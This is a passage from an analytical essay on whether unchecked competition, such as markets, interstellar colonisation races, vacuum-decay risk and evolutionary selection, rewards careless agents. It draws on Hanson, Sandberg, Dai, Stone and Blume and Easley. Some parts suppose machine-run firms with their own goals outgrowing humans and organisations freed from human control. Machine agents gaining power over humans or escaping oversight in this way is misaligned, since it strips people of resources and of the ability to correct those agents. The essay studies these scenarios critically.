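Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the wealth behind them. In an economy of unconscious machines, where one wants staples and another wants paperclips, the machines could make excellent trades, build new factories, and satisfy their preferences very well. Someone who thinks all that matters is satisfying whatever preferences exist could call this a good world, but might also have to approve of satisfying sadists.

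Suppose humans and machine-run firms with their own goals start with equal wealth, and human wealth grows at 2% a year while the firms' wealth grows at 5%. After a century, humans hold only about 5% of the total. They are also about seven times as rich as before, so most of them may be happy if they can still buy what they need at the old prices. They will be in trouble if the firms bid up the price of something that nobody can make more of, such as land. The market argument is therefore more convincing for manufactured goods than for space and raw materials, which are the main things to compete for in the long-run future.

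On ForeCast, Carlsmith added that markets already depend on limits. Bakers compete on bread because the law stops them from burning down each other's shops. The success of markets is therefore evidence for competition under enforced rules, but little evidence of what would happen without them.

People also argue that competition deserves trust because it produced everything they now value. Carlsmith responds with an analogy in which a small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which creates a big one, and each new fish eats its creator. The middle-sized fish has good reason to be glad that the process got as far as itself, but it would be foolish to conclude that the process should continue.

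### Growth for its own sake

Some people would welcome a world of power maximisers. The philosopher Nick Land, as Carlsmith understands him, believes that capitalism has always been heading towards the pursuit of power and growth as ends in themselves, and that this pursuit is already at work in society today. Land seems most attracted to intelligence, which he sees as having a will to keep thinking. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what the growth is for, because the growth of intelligence is the most valuable thing happening. Humans were one stage of it. Asking later minds to hold back to satisfy human preferences would be as parochial as an earlier species forbidding language to protect its own way of life.

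Carlsmith dislikes valuing power for its own sake, but he takes Land's admiration for knowledge and intelligence seriously. Like many others who write about these questions, he assumes that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, and he wants to check this assumption. If it is true, a brilliant agent could still want nothing of value. However, even someone who shares Land's admiration for intelligence needn't welcome unrestrained competition, because competition favors whatever thinking helps an agent win. An agent curious only about what it needed for its next battle might defeat one that wanted to understand the universe.

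### If one competitor can destroy everything

Most of the benefits that Hanson and Bostrom attribute to a world of many powers depend on somebody surviving each failure. A ruined state can learn from its neighbours only if they survive its ruin. If a single reckless group could destroy everything within reach, for example by triggering vacuum decay, each additional independent power would add to the danger. If a thousand such powers each had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing such a disaster, the total risk would be about 1% a year, and the chance of getting through two centuries would be about 14%.

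Hanson allows that preventing a few exceptional dangers takes much less coordination than preventing all irreversible change. This is a reasonable answer for nuclear war, since bombs require rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can watch, but it would not work for a weapon that any small group could build in secret. Carlsmith observes that such weapons might call for the same kind of control as locusts, even if everyone's values were ordinary. An opponent of limits would then have to show either that narrow policing could reach every group able to build such a weapon, or that the risk of losing everything was still smaller than the risk of a permanent tyranny.

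## Does stopping to reflect cost much in a race for space?

How much a group loses by pausing for a long time to reflect depends partly on physics. If it waits a century before settling space, it will find almost everything still there if it has no rivals, but a rival might take all of it in that time.

Without rivals, the loss from delay comes from the expansion of the universe, which carries galaxies permanently out of reach every year. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a Future of Humanity Institute report, estimates that a traveller leaving now at the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 15 billion light years (4.71 billion parsecs) away. Each year of delay shrinks that limit by about one light year. A delay of 100 years therefore loses about one part in 50 million of the reachable volume, and 10,000 years about one part in 500,000. The loss is a little under one galaxy a year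 out of several billion, which supports Christiano's remark that such delays are small on an astronomical scale.

A solitary group should therefore reflect for 10,000 years if doing so would improve the outcome by more than about 0.0002%. It should worry much more about going extinct while it waits. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, it would lose about 1% of its expected future over 10,000 years, roughly 5,000 times what it would lose to cosmic expansion.

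### The frontier in Hanson's model

The best-known argument that rivals would change this is in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagines colonists sending "seeds" to stars, where they grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so the first seed to land keeps the star. Technology has stopped improving, and nothing travels faster than light. The colonists' values vary, their colonies act independently, and the process goes on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

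The number of a colony's seeds that survive their journey is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the wealth the colony has accumulated after paying for its launcher, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. The speed of a line of colonies is the length of each hop divided by the time from one landing to the next, including the time spent growing. At the frontier, selection favours the strategy that makes this speed as high as possible while keeping G at 1 or above.

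Suppose each hop takes 20 years of flight and one seed in 100 survives. One colony grows for 20 years, launches 1,000 seeds and founds ten new colonies. Another grows for ten years, launches 100 seeds and founds one. The second colony's descendants hop every 30 years instead of every 40, so they reach the unclaimed stars first. If frontier colonies were each still founding more than one new colony, they could spread faster by launching fewer seeds sooner. In equilibrium, therefore, only one seed from each frontier colony survives on average, and nearly everything the colony produces goes into seeds that die.

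Selection also favours tough seeds. If a design halves the danger per light year, a seed that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving now has a one-in-a-million chance. A million of the tougher seeds would yield as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

A colony that spends even a few years on reflection falls behind in this race unless it makes up the time elsewhere. But Hanson also finds that the most competitive colonists don't leave home immediately. While a colony's wealth is growing ever faster, it does better to wait, because a later launch can be so much larger. If seeds face a constant danger per light year, frontier colonists launch only once growth at home has started to slow. He suggests that colonists with these preferences would not leave our solar system until economic growth, which has sped up over history, starts to slow. A group could reflect during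 that period without falling far behind, as long as its economy kept growing as fast as its rivals'.

The frontier colonists don't use up everything either. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Resources that take too long to exploit are useless to colonists in a hurry, so a slower wave of more patient colonists could follow and use them. The second wave would still have to be fairly fast, because if both waves start from the same place and it moves at less than 79% of the first one's speed, it will have covered less than half the volume.

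Hanson's model ignores differences in the resources needed to defend a star, and he left property rights and coordination among colonies for later research. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. So the model describes what happens if nobody coordinates and there are many generations of colonies.

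### Dai's two galaxies

Dai drew on Hanson's paper when he told Greenblatt that settling space looks more like a tragedy of the commons than a unit-sum game. He offered a small model of his own, in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player uses up some of what it owns, and the second galaxy is then divided in proportion to what each has spent. If A spends a and B spends b, A's payoff is

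(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

As A spends more, its share of the new galaxy grows at a rate of b / (a + b)² per unit spent. A should keep spending until this rate falls to 1, when it gains only as much as it spends. Since the players are in the same position, both spend the same amount, c, so c / (4c²) = 1 and c = 0.25. Each spends half of its original holding, keeps 0.25 and wins 0.5 of the new galaxy, for a total of 0.75. If they had divided the new galaxy equally without a race, each would have had 1.

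When two ordinary players race, neither gains on the other, so the resources they spend on racing are wasted. Dai did not work out what would happen if one player were a locust, but his formula can be applied to that case. The locust spends its whole 0.5 of the first galaxy. The other player's best reply is to spend an amount a that satisfies (a + 0.5)² = 0.5, which is about 0.21. The locust gets about 71% of the new galaxy and the careful player gets 29%. Including what it kept of the first galaxy, the careful player ends with about 0.59 of a galaxy, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival.

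The gap widens if the players go on to compete for more galaxies of the same size. If the locust again spends everything and the careful player again plans only one galaxy ahead, the locust takes about 84% of the third galaxy and 92% of the fourth. The careful player nearly stops competing and is left with about 0.62 of a galaxy, while the locust keeps using up each galaxy to reach the next.

But the result changes if the players compete for a billion galaxies at once instead of one at a time. Then even a 1% larger share is worth millions of galaxies, so the careful player would also burn everything it had. It would match the locust and win half. Together they would have burned one galaxy to gain a billion, which is very little waste. So the damage in Dai's model comes from having to burn each galaxy to reach the next, and it depends heavily on how many hops colonisation takes.

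### How much energy it takes

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that colonisation would take very few hops. They imagine taking Mercury apart, which they calculate would take about 31 years, and using the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors would power launchers that fire a probe directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and anything else it needs. After two or three stages, the replicators would have reached nearly every star.

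They estimate how long the Sun would have to shine to power all the launches, assuming the collectors capture a third of its output and the launchers waste half of what they receive. Their preferred replicator weighs 30 grams, a guess based partly on how much an acorn can do with one gram. Their upper limit for a replicator's weight is 500 tonnes.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed with 30-gram replicators | Sunlight needed with 500-tonne replicators |
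|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Nobody has built any of this technology, though Armstrong and Sandberg think humanity could probably do it in the foreseeable future. Their conclusion about energy doesn't depend on precise figures, since even 11,400 years of sunlight is only about two millionths of the Sun's remaining output. This supports Greenblatt's guess that a tiny share of resources could send an enormous number of fast probes.

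Colonists in a race might still want to go faster than 99% of light speed. Reaching 99.9% takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram as reaching 99%, and reaching 99.99% takes roughly three times as much again. Each step cuts the probe's lag behind light by nine tenths, so over a billion light years the lag falls from about ten million years to one million, and then to 100,000. A commenter on Dai's argument said that after enough nines, more speed would give no meaningful advantage. That is true of the territory a lone civilisation can reach, but it is less clear in a race, because if the first to land keeps the star, arriving even a day earlier would secure it.

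Sandberg finds that if two groups race to launch probes from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the richer one gets everything. It sends equally heavy probes to the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make them slightly faster. This is a problem for the strategy-stealing argument, which implies that a group with 49% of resources will end up with about 49%. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a few good targets, but the richer group could do the same if it found out.

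Beyond a certain speed, though, spending more can't make a probe faster, because collisions with interstellar gas would overheat it. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, while a long, thin probe could reach about 99.995%. Once both groups are at the limit, which one wins each star depends on luck, and a group can improve its odds only by sending more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets.

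Dai's formula describes this lottery well, since each player's share of the new galaxy equals its share of the tickets. He suggested that players might put more resources into extra colony ships and escorts once greater speed was no longer useful. So both sides of the exchange may be right. Speed may take few resources, as Greenblatt and Sandberg expect, but the competitors could still use any amount of resources on tickets.

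How much colonists would burn in a race depends on whether they travel to each galaxy directly or in stages. If they launch directly to every galaxy, they can burn at most the resources they start with, which are a tiny part of the total. Dai asked what would happen if colonists could only aim at galaxies within a certain range, perhaps ten times the average distance between neighbours, and could extract a star's energy quickly by feeding it to small black holes. Colonists in each newly settled galaxy would then have tempting targets nearby and could burn that galaxy's resources to reach them. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post, also proposes a method that it describes as more efficient than launching everything from one solar system.

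Sandberg finds some reason to stop along the way. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so a probe launched at half the speed of light gets almost twice as far if it stops to re-accelerate every billion years. These stops take very little energy because only the probe has to be accelerated again. He concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste much, except when competitors at the speed limit bet on sending large numbers of probes or need huge numbers of spares to survive the trip. This seems to be the best current answer, though it rests on one analysis of hypothetical probes.

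### Starting late against a rival

A group that starts late can try to make up the time by sending faster probes. According to Sandberg, a late group with probes at speed v₂ reaches a star at distance L before a rival with probes at a lower speed v₁ if its delay is less than L/v₁ − L/v₂. Over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a delay of about one year.

The table below applies this rule to a rival that launches immediately at 99% of light speed. Its last two rows ignore the expansion of the universe, so they are only rough estimates.

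| | 100-year delay | 10,000-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with no rival | 1 part in 50 million | 1 part in 500,000 |
| Distance within which the late group can't overtake | 9,900 light years | 990,000 light years |
| Extra launch energy needed to draw level after a billion light years | 0.0006% | 0.06% |

If the group that launches later can go even slightly faster than its rival did, it can still win nearly all of the distant galaxies, which make up nearly all galaxies. The rival can't speed up probes already on their way. This gives sensible competitors a reason to wait for better technology, and Sandberg suggests they might all wait until it stops improving. But the richest group would then win, so weaker groups would be tempted to launch early and in secret.

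If the rival launched at the highest possible speed, the late group could never catch up. A group that would otherwise have won half of the galaxies would get almost none, whether it was late by 100 years or by one. Even if there were only a 1% chance that such a rival existed, a group that waited 100 years would lose about 1% of its expected share, about 500,000 times what it would lose to the expansion of the universe.

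The late group also loses the stars close to home, which are disproportionately valuable in a race because their energy can power faster long trips. In Sandberg's example, two groups race to a target 200 light years away. One has 80% of a solar system's resources, travels at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for the long trip, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend at least seven years gathering energy, but no more than about 40.

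A late launch can be an advantage if the group spends the delay gathering resources, but not if it only thinks. A reflective group could do both by having machines gather resources while its people think, but it would have to settle the nearest stars before it finished reflecting, which some proposals for a long reflection would forbid.

### Why nobody can call the probes back

A group can partly undo its own launch by signalling the probe to do nothing when it arrives, provided the probe was built to obey. If the group sends the signal 100 years after launching a probe at 99% of light speed, the signal will catch up after another 9,900 years, long before the probe reaches another large galaxy. The group couldn't call the probe back, because a probe able to return would have to be far heavier. In the antimatter design, a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of about 3 kilograms just to stop,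 while a probe that could stop, fly home and stop again would have to weigh about 36 tonnes.

Nobody can do this to a rival's probes. The probes need not accept outside commands, and catching one would mean finding an object of a few kilograms in thousands of light years of empty space. After it lands and copies itself, there would be more than one to catch.

A race to launch would therefore hurt some kinds of reflection much more than others. A group that only wonders what to build can launch with the rest and send instructions later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. But a group that wonders whether anyone should launch can't do this, because launching would decide the matter. It might be asking whether the probes could cause a disaster, whether the colonies would need common laws, or whether the minds that steer the probes can suffer. A reader of Shulman's essay raised this last worry, imagining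 that running out of energy might feel to a probe like starving to death.

### Holding what you reach

The argument so far assumes that whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Sandberg assumes this partly because a civilisation that can turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. The invader would have made the trip for nothing, so it would have no reason to come. He notes that this wouldn't deter an invader who wanted something other than resources.

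A reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that space is defence dominant, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort. The reader reasoned that attackers must use a lot of resources to cross enormous distances, while the owner is already there and can build defences with a small fraction of what it holds. As a counterargument, the reader suggested that the most efficient structures in space may be too large and flimsy to dodge incoming fire, so an owner might have to choose between using its resources well and keeping them safe. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

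The same reader's estimate that unchecked locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20% seems to follow from the 80% guess, if locusts take everything in the 20% of cases where attack is easier and very little in the rest. Both numbers are informal, and the estimated loss also depends on the careful groups launching along with the locusts, so that easy defence protects the stars these groups reach. If they are still reflecting when the locusts leave, easy defence protects the locusts' stars instead, and the loss could be far more than 20%.

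A different reader pointed out another drawback of easy defence. If a distant settlement started torturing its inhabitants, nobody could invade to stop it.

### When half is worth less than half

Dai also doubts that half of the universe's resources would be worth half as much as all of them. His example is using black holes to get rid of entropy, the disorder that computing and other work produce. The entropy a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. If a civilisation's value were proportional to the entropy it could dispose of, twice the mass would be worth four times as much.

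If value rises with the square of resources and everything together is worth 1, half is worth only 0.25, and the 71-to-29 split against a locust becomes roughly 0.50 to 0.09 in value. This also affects how much risk a group should take. Suppose a group can choose between a certain half and a 40% chance of everything, otherwise nothing. If value rises in proportion to resources, it should take the half, which is worth 0.5, over the gamble, which is worth 0.4. If value rises with the square, the gamble is still worth 0.4 but the half only 0.25, so even a group with good values would have reason to be reckless.

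This probably matters less across the whole universe than within one region. To build a larger black hole, a civilisation has to bring mass together, and the expansion of the universe is pulling separate clusters of galaxies apart. The values of separate clusters may therefore add up, making half of the clusters worth about half of the total. Within a single cluster, the first civilisation to arrive would still have a strong reason to want all of it.

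Sandberg raises a different concern, that competitors might use resources too early. He cites earlier work suggesting that resources will be far more useful in the distant future, so using them too early could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10³⁰. On that view, competitors who burned a galaxy for speed would give up much more than the galaxy is worth today. He therefore thinks it could be dangerous to let settlement go ahead without good rules. Once colonies are too far apart for enforcement, nobody can correct the rules they left with.

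### Vacuum decay

Some dangers could destroy the territory itself. The most extreme is vacuum decay, which Greenblatt listed as an exception to his claim. In vacuum decay, a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at nearly the speed of light. This can happen only if empty space isn't already in its lowest possible energy state. Even then, it is extremely unlikely to happen by itself over cosmological periods, but an advanced civilisation might be able to start it by concentrating enough energy in a tiny space.

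The reader who guessed 80% for defence dominance gave about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could trigger vacuum decay, citing the best-informed people they had heard from. Jordan Stone, who has surveyed threats to a galactic civilisation, gives a 50% chance that it is physically possible. These guesses are about slightly different things, and neither is based on a calculation.

Vacuum decay gives nobody any territory, so the reader treated it separately from defence dominance. Defences wouldn't help, since nobody could see the bubble coming. A few agents might still want to cause it, and some could use it as a threat. Another reader suggested that an impatient agent with patient rivals might start a bubble in the middle of its own territory. The outer parts would last long enough for the agent to use but not long enough to be worth stealing.

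Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that dangers like this make humanity less safe as it spreads through space. Spreading out is often said to protect humanity because no single disaster could reach everyone, and he accepts this for asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war. But some disasters, such as vacuum decay or self-replicating machines built to kill, could cross the whole galaxy. Each new settlement is another place where someone could start one, perhaps with good intentions such as ending suffering on a vast scale.

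His argument depends on small chances adding up. Suppose each of a million star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster. The total risk is then one in a million per year, so the chance that it has happened reaches 50% after about 700,000 years and 95% after three million, which is a very short time for a galaxy. Stone concludes that people may need extremely effective government across the galaxy, and may have to set it up before they leave the solar system, because messages between stars take years and colonies soon become hard to supervise.

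The conclusion is too strong if the risk falls over time. If the total risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, it would never add up to more than 2%. Better surveillance might reduce the risk this way, or people might learn that the most dangerous disasters are impossible. Stone rates none of the threats on his list as both certainly possible and certainly fatal to a galactic civilisation. Expansion should also help eventually, if the civilisation survives long enough. Sandberg expects separate clusters of galaxies to lose all contact after about 100 billion years, and from then on even a bubble of vacuum decay couldn't spread from one to another.

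Stone's argument also gives a group that expects to win the race a reason not to start it. If the group rushes out before there are rules, it may gain most of a galaxy in which any one of a million settlements could destroy the rest. A selfish group that understood this would want the rules first. A group that had never thought about it would launch, and the others would have to follow without rules or let it take the stars.

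## Does competition select for less careful agents?

Some groups may send out their probes without thinking about the dangers. If many groups compete for long enough and such haste gives an advantage, most of the survivors will be hasty, even if none of them chose haste as a way to beat more careful groups. Bostrom's mindless firms spread in this way, and so do the colonists at Hanson's frontier. Biologists and economists have used simulated animals, traders and players of simple games to study whether haste is an advantage. Their answers differ, partly because there are many ways to be careless. An agent can decide on too little evidence, overrate its own strength, stake too much on one bet or ignore the distant future, and these habits have very different effects on how well it competes.

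### Choosing quickly or choosing well

A hermit crab examines an empty shell thoroughly before moving in if no other crab is around, but has to hurry if a nearby rival may take it first. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015) simulated choices of this kind in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*. Each of their 1,024 agents held an urn of known value and could draw samples from a second urn, whose average value it didn't know. After each draw, it could keep its own urn, take the other one or draw again. Successful agents had more offspring, which inherited their decision rule with small random changes. Each simulation ran for 500,000 rounds.

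Agents that chose alone evolved to take more samples when the draws were noisier. They earned 3.12 on average, compared with 3.33 for perfect choices and 2.5 for random ones. In a second version, two agents competed for the same unknown urn, and the first to decide ended the game. These agents adjusted their sampling less to the noise but still earned 3.01, close to the maximum average of 3.125. In the harshest version, each agent could take the other's urn and leave its own behind. Agents then evolved to decide after a single draw, however noisy the draws were, and earned 2.49.

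Hintze and colleagues point out that agents choosing at random would have earned as much. But the average in that version could hardly have differed, because two agents were dividing two urns and one's gain was the other's loss, so haste didn't make them poorer as a group. Haste would be more worrying if the agents were choosing something that affected everyone, such as which engine to use, and a wrong choice could shrink the total. The simulation is good evidence that the fear of losing a prize can remove nearly all care, but it doesn't measure how much damage this would do.

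Careful agents can also undermine themselves by succeeding. *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (Tomlin, Rand and colleagues, 2015) simulates agents that search for food. An agent acting automatically eats whatever it finds, while one acting deliberately works out how much to eat and stores the rest, so it gets more benefit from the same food. But if the two find the same food at the same moment, the automatic agent gets all of it, because it doesn't stop to think. The population starts out entirely automatic, and offspring inherit their parent's probability of acting deliberately, with small changes.

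Deliberation spread when food was scarce and there were few agents. In a crowded population, agents competed for the same food too often for deliberation to be worthwhile, and when food was plentiful, storing it brought little benefit. In one version, well-fed populations could grow. Deliberation spread at first, but it supported a larger, more crowded population, and automatic behaviour returned. In another version, deliberate agents with energy to spare could make their environment richer, as human inventors do. The richer environment favoured agents that didn't deliberate. As they spread, the environment declined until deliberation was worthwhile again, and the cycle repeated.

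Deliberate agents clearly won in one harsh setting, where a population had to eat very efficiently just to maintain its size. Small populations died out before they could evolve that efficiency, but large ones lasted long enough to become almost entirely deliberate.

The results were similar whenever automatic agents won more than half of the contested food, but they depend on deliberate agents having to think before they grab. An agent that took the food immediately and then decided how much to eat would have both advantages, which is what flexible influence is supposed to provide. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that deliberate agents might remain common if they could anticipate the effects of their own success, but they left this for later models.

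### Getting others to back down

Overconfident agents can gain by claiming things that stronger rivals are too unsure to fight for. In an evolutionary model from 2011, two individuals compete for a resource without knowing for certain who is stronger, and each claims the resource if it believes it is stronger. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. Populations tend to become overconfident as long as the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting. Accurate self-assessment is stable only under limited conditions.

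Suppose a carcass is worth 10 and each animal loses 2 if they fight. One animal correctly estimates that it has a 40% chance of being the stronger, and there is an even chance that its rival will back off. The expected value of claiming the carcass is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 10 − 2), or 6. An animal that claims only when it thinks it is the stronger would leave the carcass, while one that overrated itself would claim it. If each animal lost 20 in a fight instead, the expected value of claiming would be −3, and overconfidence would be a disadvantage.

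Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argue that explanations of this kind need to distinguish biased beliefs from biased actions. In the example, a third animal could know that it was probably weaker and still claim the carcass whenever the expected gain outweighed the expected harm. It would do as well as the overconfident animal when fights did little harm and better when they did serious harm. So overconfidence helps creatures that act on a simple feeling of strength, but agents able to plan the settlement of a galaxy can presumably make this calculation.

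An agent can also gain by being slow to learn. In *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) simulated pairs of players who repeatedly play the same game and sometimes switch strategies. An effective learner nearly always switches to whatever would earn a higher payoff against the other player's current choice. A less effective learner gives less weight to payoffs and often switches by chance.

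In a snowdrift game, each player would rather the other did some necessary job, but both suffer if nobody does it. The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* compares this to a shared office kitchen. A colleague who hardly notices the mess cleans less often, so the one who notices it learns to clean. In one such game, the less effective learner earned 0.86 on average and the more effective one earned 0.52.

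This advantage has limits. When Couto and colleagues let learning ability evolve from nothing in the same game, it rose at first and then settled at a moderate level, about a third of the better learner's level in the earlier contest. In this game, both players do badly if neither cooperates, as when two coworkers both ignore the mess and end up with a dirty kitchen. In most prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, effective learners won and learning ability kept rising. This left everyone worse off, because better learners cheated more. In some stag hunts, where players gain most by cooperating but risk a loss if the other doesn't, the population split into good learners and bad ones.

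The office kitchen resembles Dai's button game, in which A gives way because B won't. In both, carelessness helps an agent only if the other side notices it and adjusts. A careless agent gains nothing this way against a rival that can't see what the agent is doing, or against a physical danger that stubbornness doesn't affect.

Less rational agents can even do better without taking anything from anyone. In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two players take turns either ending the game by taking the larger share of a pot or passing, which doubles the pot. A perfectly rational and selfish player takes the money immediately, because it expects the other to take it on the next turn. When the researchers let different ways of reasoning compete, this strategy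 died out. Players who were too optimistic about how long the game would last kept the pot growing. Under strong selection, they took over completely at one level of random error in reasoning and made up more than 60% of the population at a lower level. If reasoning became too error-prone, however, any kind of reasoning was a disadvantage.

### A bettor who stakes too much

In most of these models, careless agents gain because of what other agents do, but a bettor playing against chance has no other agents to gain from. Suppose two people each start with $1,000 and bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin toss that they win 60% of the time. The careful one stakes 20% of their current wealth on each toss, the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and the bold one stakes 60%.

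| | Careful bettor | Bold bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after a win | × 1.2 | × 1.6 |
| Wealth after a loss | × 0.8 | × 0.4 |
| Expected growth per toss | 4% | 12% |
| Expected wealth after 100 tosses | $50,500 | $83.5 million |
| Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | $7,490 | $0.21 |

After 100 tosses, the bold bettor's expected wealth is about 1,650 times the careful bettor's, but nearly all of it comes from a few very lucky runs. With the average number of wins, the bold bettor ends up with 21 cents. A win followed by a loss leaves the careful bettor with 96% of what they had and the bold one with 64%, and wins aren't frequent enough to make up for the bold bettor's larger loss. The bold bettor needs at least 71 wins in 100 tosses to finish ahead, which has a probability of about 1.5%. After 1,000 tosses, the probability of being ahead is below one in a billion.

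Bold betting can be rational by the bettor's own values. Someone who values money in proportion to the amount should stake everything on every toss, since that gives the highest expected wealth, even though it makes ruin almost certain. The same is true of a group that values the future in proportion to its share of it. A long series of gambles would eliminate nearly all such groups and leave the careful ones. The earlier example had the opposite result, with a cautious group losing influence to bold survivors, because it involved only a single gamble.

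### What markets reward

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have examined whether markets transfer wealth from investors with bad judgement to those with good judgement. Their 2006 paper *The Market Organism* gives an example with two possible events and two assets, one paying out for each event. Traders save the same share of their wealth each period and divide their savings between the assets according to how likely they think each event is.

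The bold bettor stakes the same amount as a careful bettor who thought the coin had an 80% chance of landing in their favour. So suppose two equally rich traders bet against each other on the same coin, one believing the true figure of 60% and the other believing 80%. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, each time the likelier side comes up, and by 0.4/0.2, or 2, each time the other side does. After ten tosses, six of them landing on the likelier side, the accurate trader is about 2.8 times as rich as the other. After 100 tosses in the same proportion, the accurate trader is about 35,000 times as rich.

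More generally, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ p log(p/q)

Here β is how much the trader values the next period compared with the present one, p is the true probability of each event and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are and is zero if they are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

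Patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs. The trader who believes the probability is 80% has an error term of about 0.105. If they save 95% of their wealth each period and the accurate trader saves 85%, the difference in log β is 0.111. This exceeds the error term, so the mistaken trader eventually owns nearly everything, and prices stay wrong forever.

The index also gives a rough measure of how much reflection is worth. A trader who believes 62% instead of 60% has an error term of only 0.0008. A single review that corrected this error but cost 10% of their wealth would take about 125 periods to pay for itself. If the correction instead required constant checking that cost more than 0.08% of their wealth per period, they would do better to leave the error uncorrected. For the trader who believes 80%, the same review would pay for itself in about one period. So competition in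 such a market favors agents who correct large errors but can disadvantage those who try to correct small ones.

Open-mindedness can also be a disadvantage. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) compares traders who learn from experience. All else equal, the market favours traders whose initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. Among these, it favours those with fewer unknowns to estimate, because they learn faster. A reflective agent that takes many strange possibilities seriously would therefore lose ground to one that happened to consider only a few, including the right one.

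None of this means that markets favour caution in the strict sense. In the basic model, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, as long as traders are somewhat averse to risk and would find it intolerable to have nothing. Traders in the model also can't steal from one another or destroy the economy, so nobody has to give up wealth to avoid a catastrophe.

Blume and Easley (2010) write in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that the result can also fail when markets are incomplete, when consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated. A market is incomplete if traders can't insure against everything that might happen. In such a market, a trader who wrongly expects disaster might save more than everyone else, and the extra savings might outweigh the error. Any market covering the long-run future would be incomplete, because nobody could collect an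 insurance payout after the end of the world.

*Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) changes the assumptions about how investors value risk and time. Under these assumptions, investors with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside those with more accurate beliefs, or come to dominate them.

Another exception favours cautious firms. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually. Firms that follow certain other rules have some chance of surviving forever, so in the long run hardly any survivors have been maximising profits. A firm that keeps larger reserves gives up some shareholder value but is less likely to go bankrupt.

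### Taking the long view

Biological selection doesn't seem to have made humans very patient. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Rogers asked what interest rate people would accept if evolution had settled how they weigh the present against the future. The answer was the natural logarithm of 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. A benefit counts half as much if it comes a generation later, just as a child carries only half of each parent's genes. At 2% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about two billionths of its present value, a much steeper discount than Christiano's patient investors would apply.

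Hanson has long expected this impatience to disappear as sexual reproduction loses importance. In a 1997 message quoted by a mailing-list correspondent, The Low Golden Willow (1997), he predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians update their beliefs by the laws of probability). An agent that passes on all of its traits, as a copied program does, has no reason to halve the value of each later generation.

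In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues more broadly that planning horizons have grown and will keep growing. Animals plan for the length of a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations make modest plans for a few years. If competition continues for long enough, he expects it to produce units that care about the distant future and can plan for it effectively, and he expects these to eventually dominate. He welcomes this as a race to the top, because each nation, firm or family that learned to plan further ahead would benefit without having to coordinate with the rest.

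Hanson thinks long-term plans are bad today partly because nobody is held accountable for them. A failed five-year plan can ruin a career, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan may have retired comfortably before it fails. He suggests prediction markets as one remedy. Another would be to free some organisations from close human control and let selection favour those that planned well. He admits he is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans.

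The timing is a problem for this argument. Suppose careful groups spend 0.1% of their wealth each year preparing for a disaster that has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of destroying any group that hasn't prepared. A careless group has a 90% chance of surviving the first century, and if it does, it will be about 10% richer than a careful one. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is only about one in 22,000. Selection would eventually favour the careful groups, but this would take thousands of years, and an irreversible race for the stars might be over by then.

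Patience also makes an agent careful only about losses that matter to it. A patient locust would still consume a billion galaxies, while taking great care not to destroy itself before it finished.

### A race with one prize

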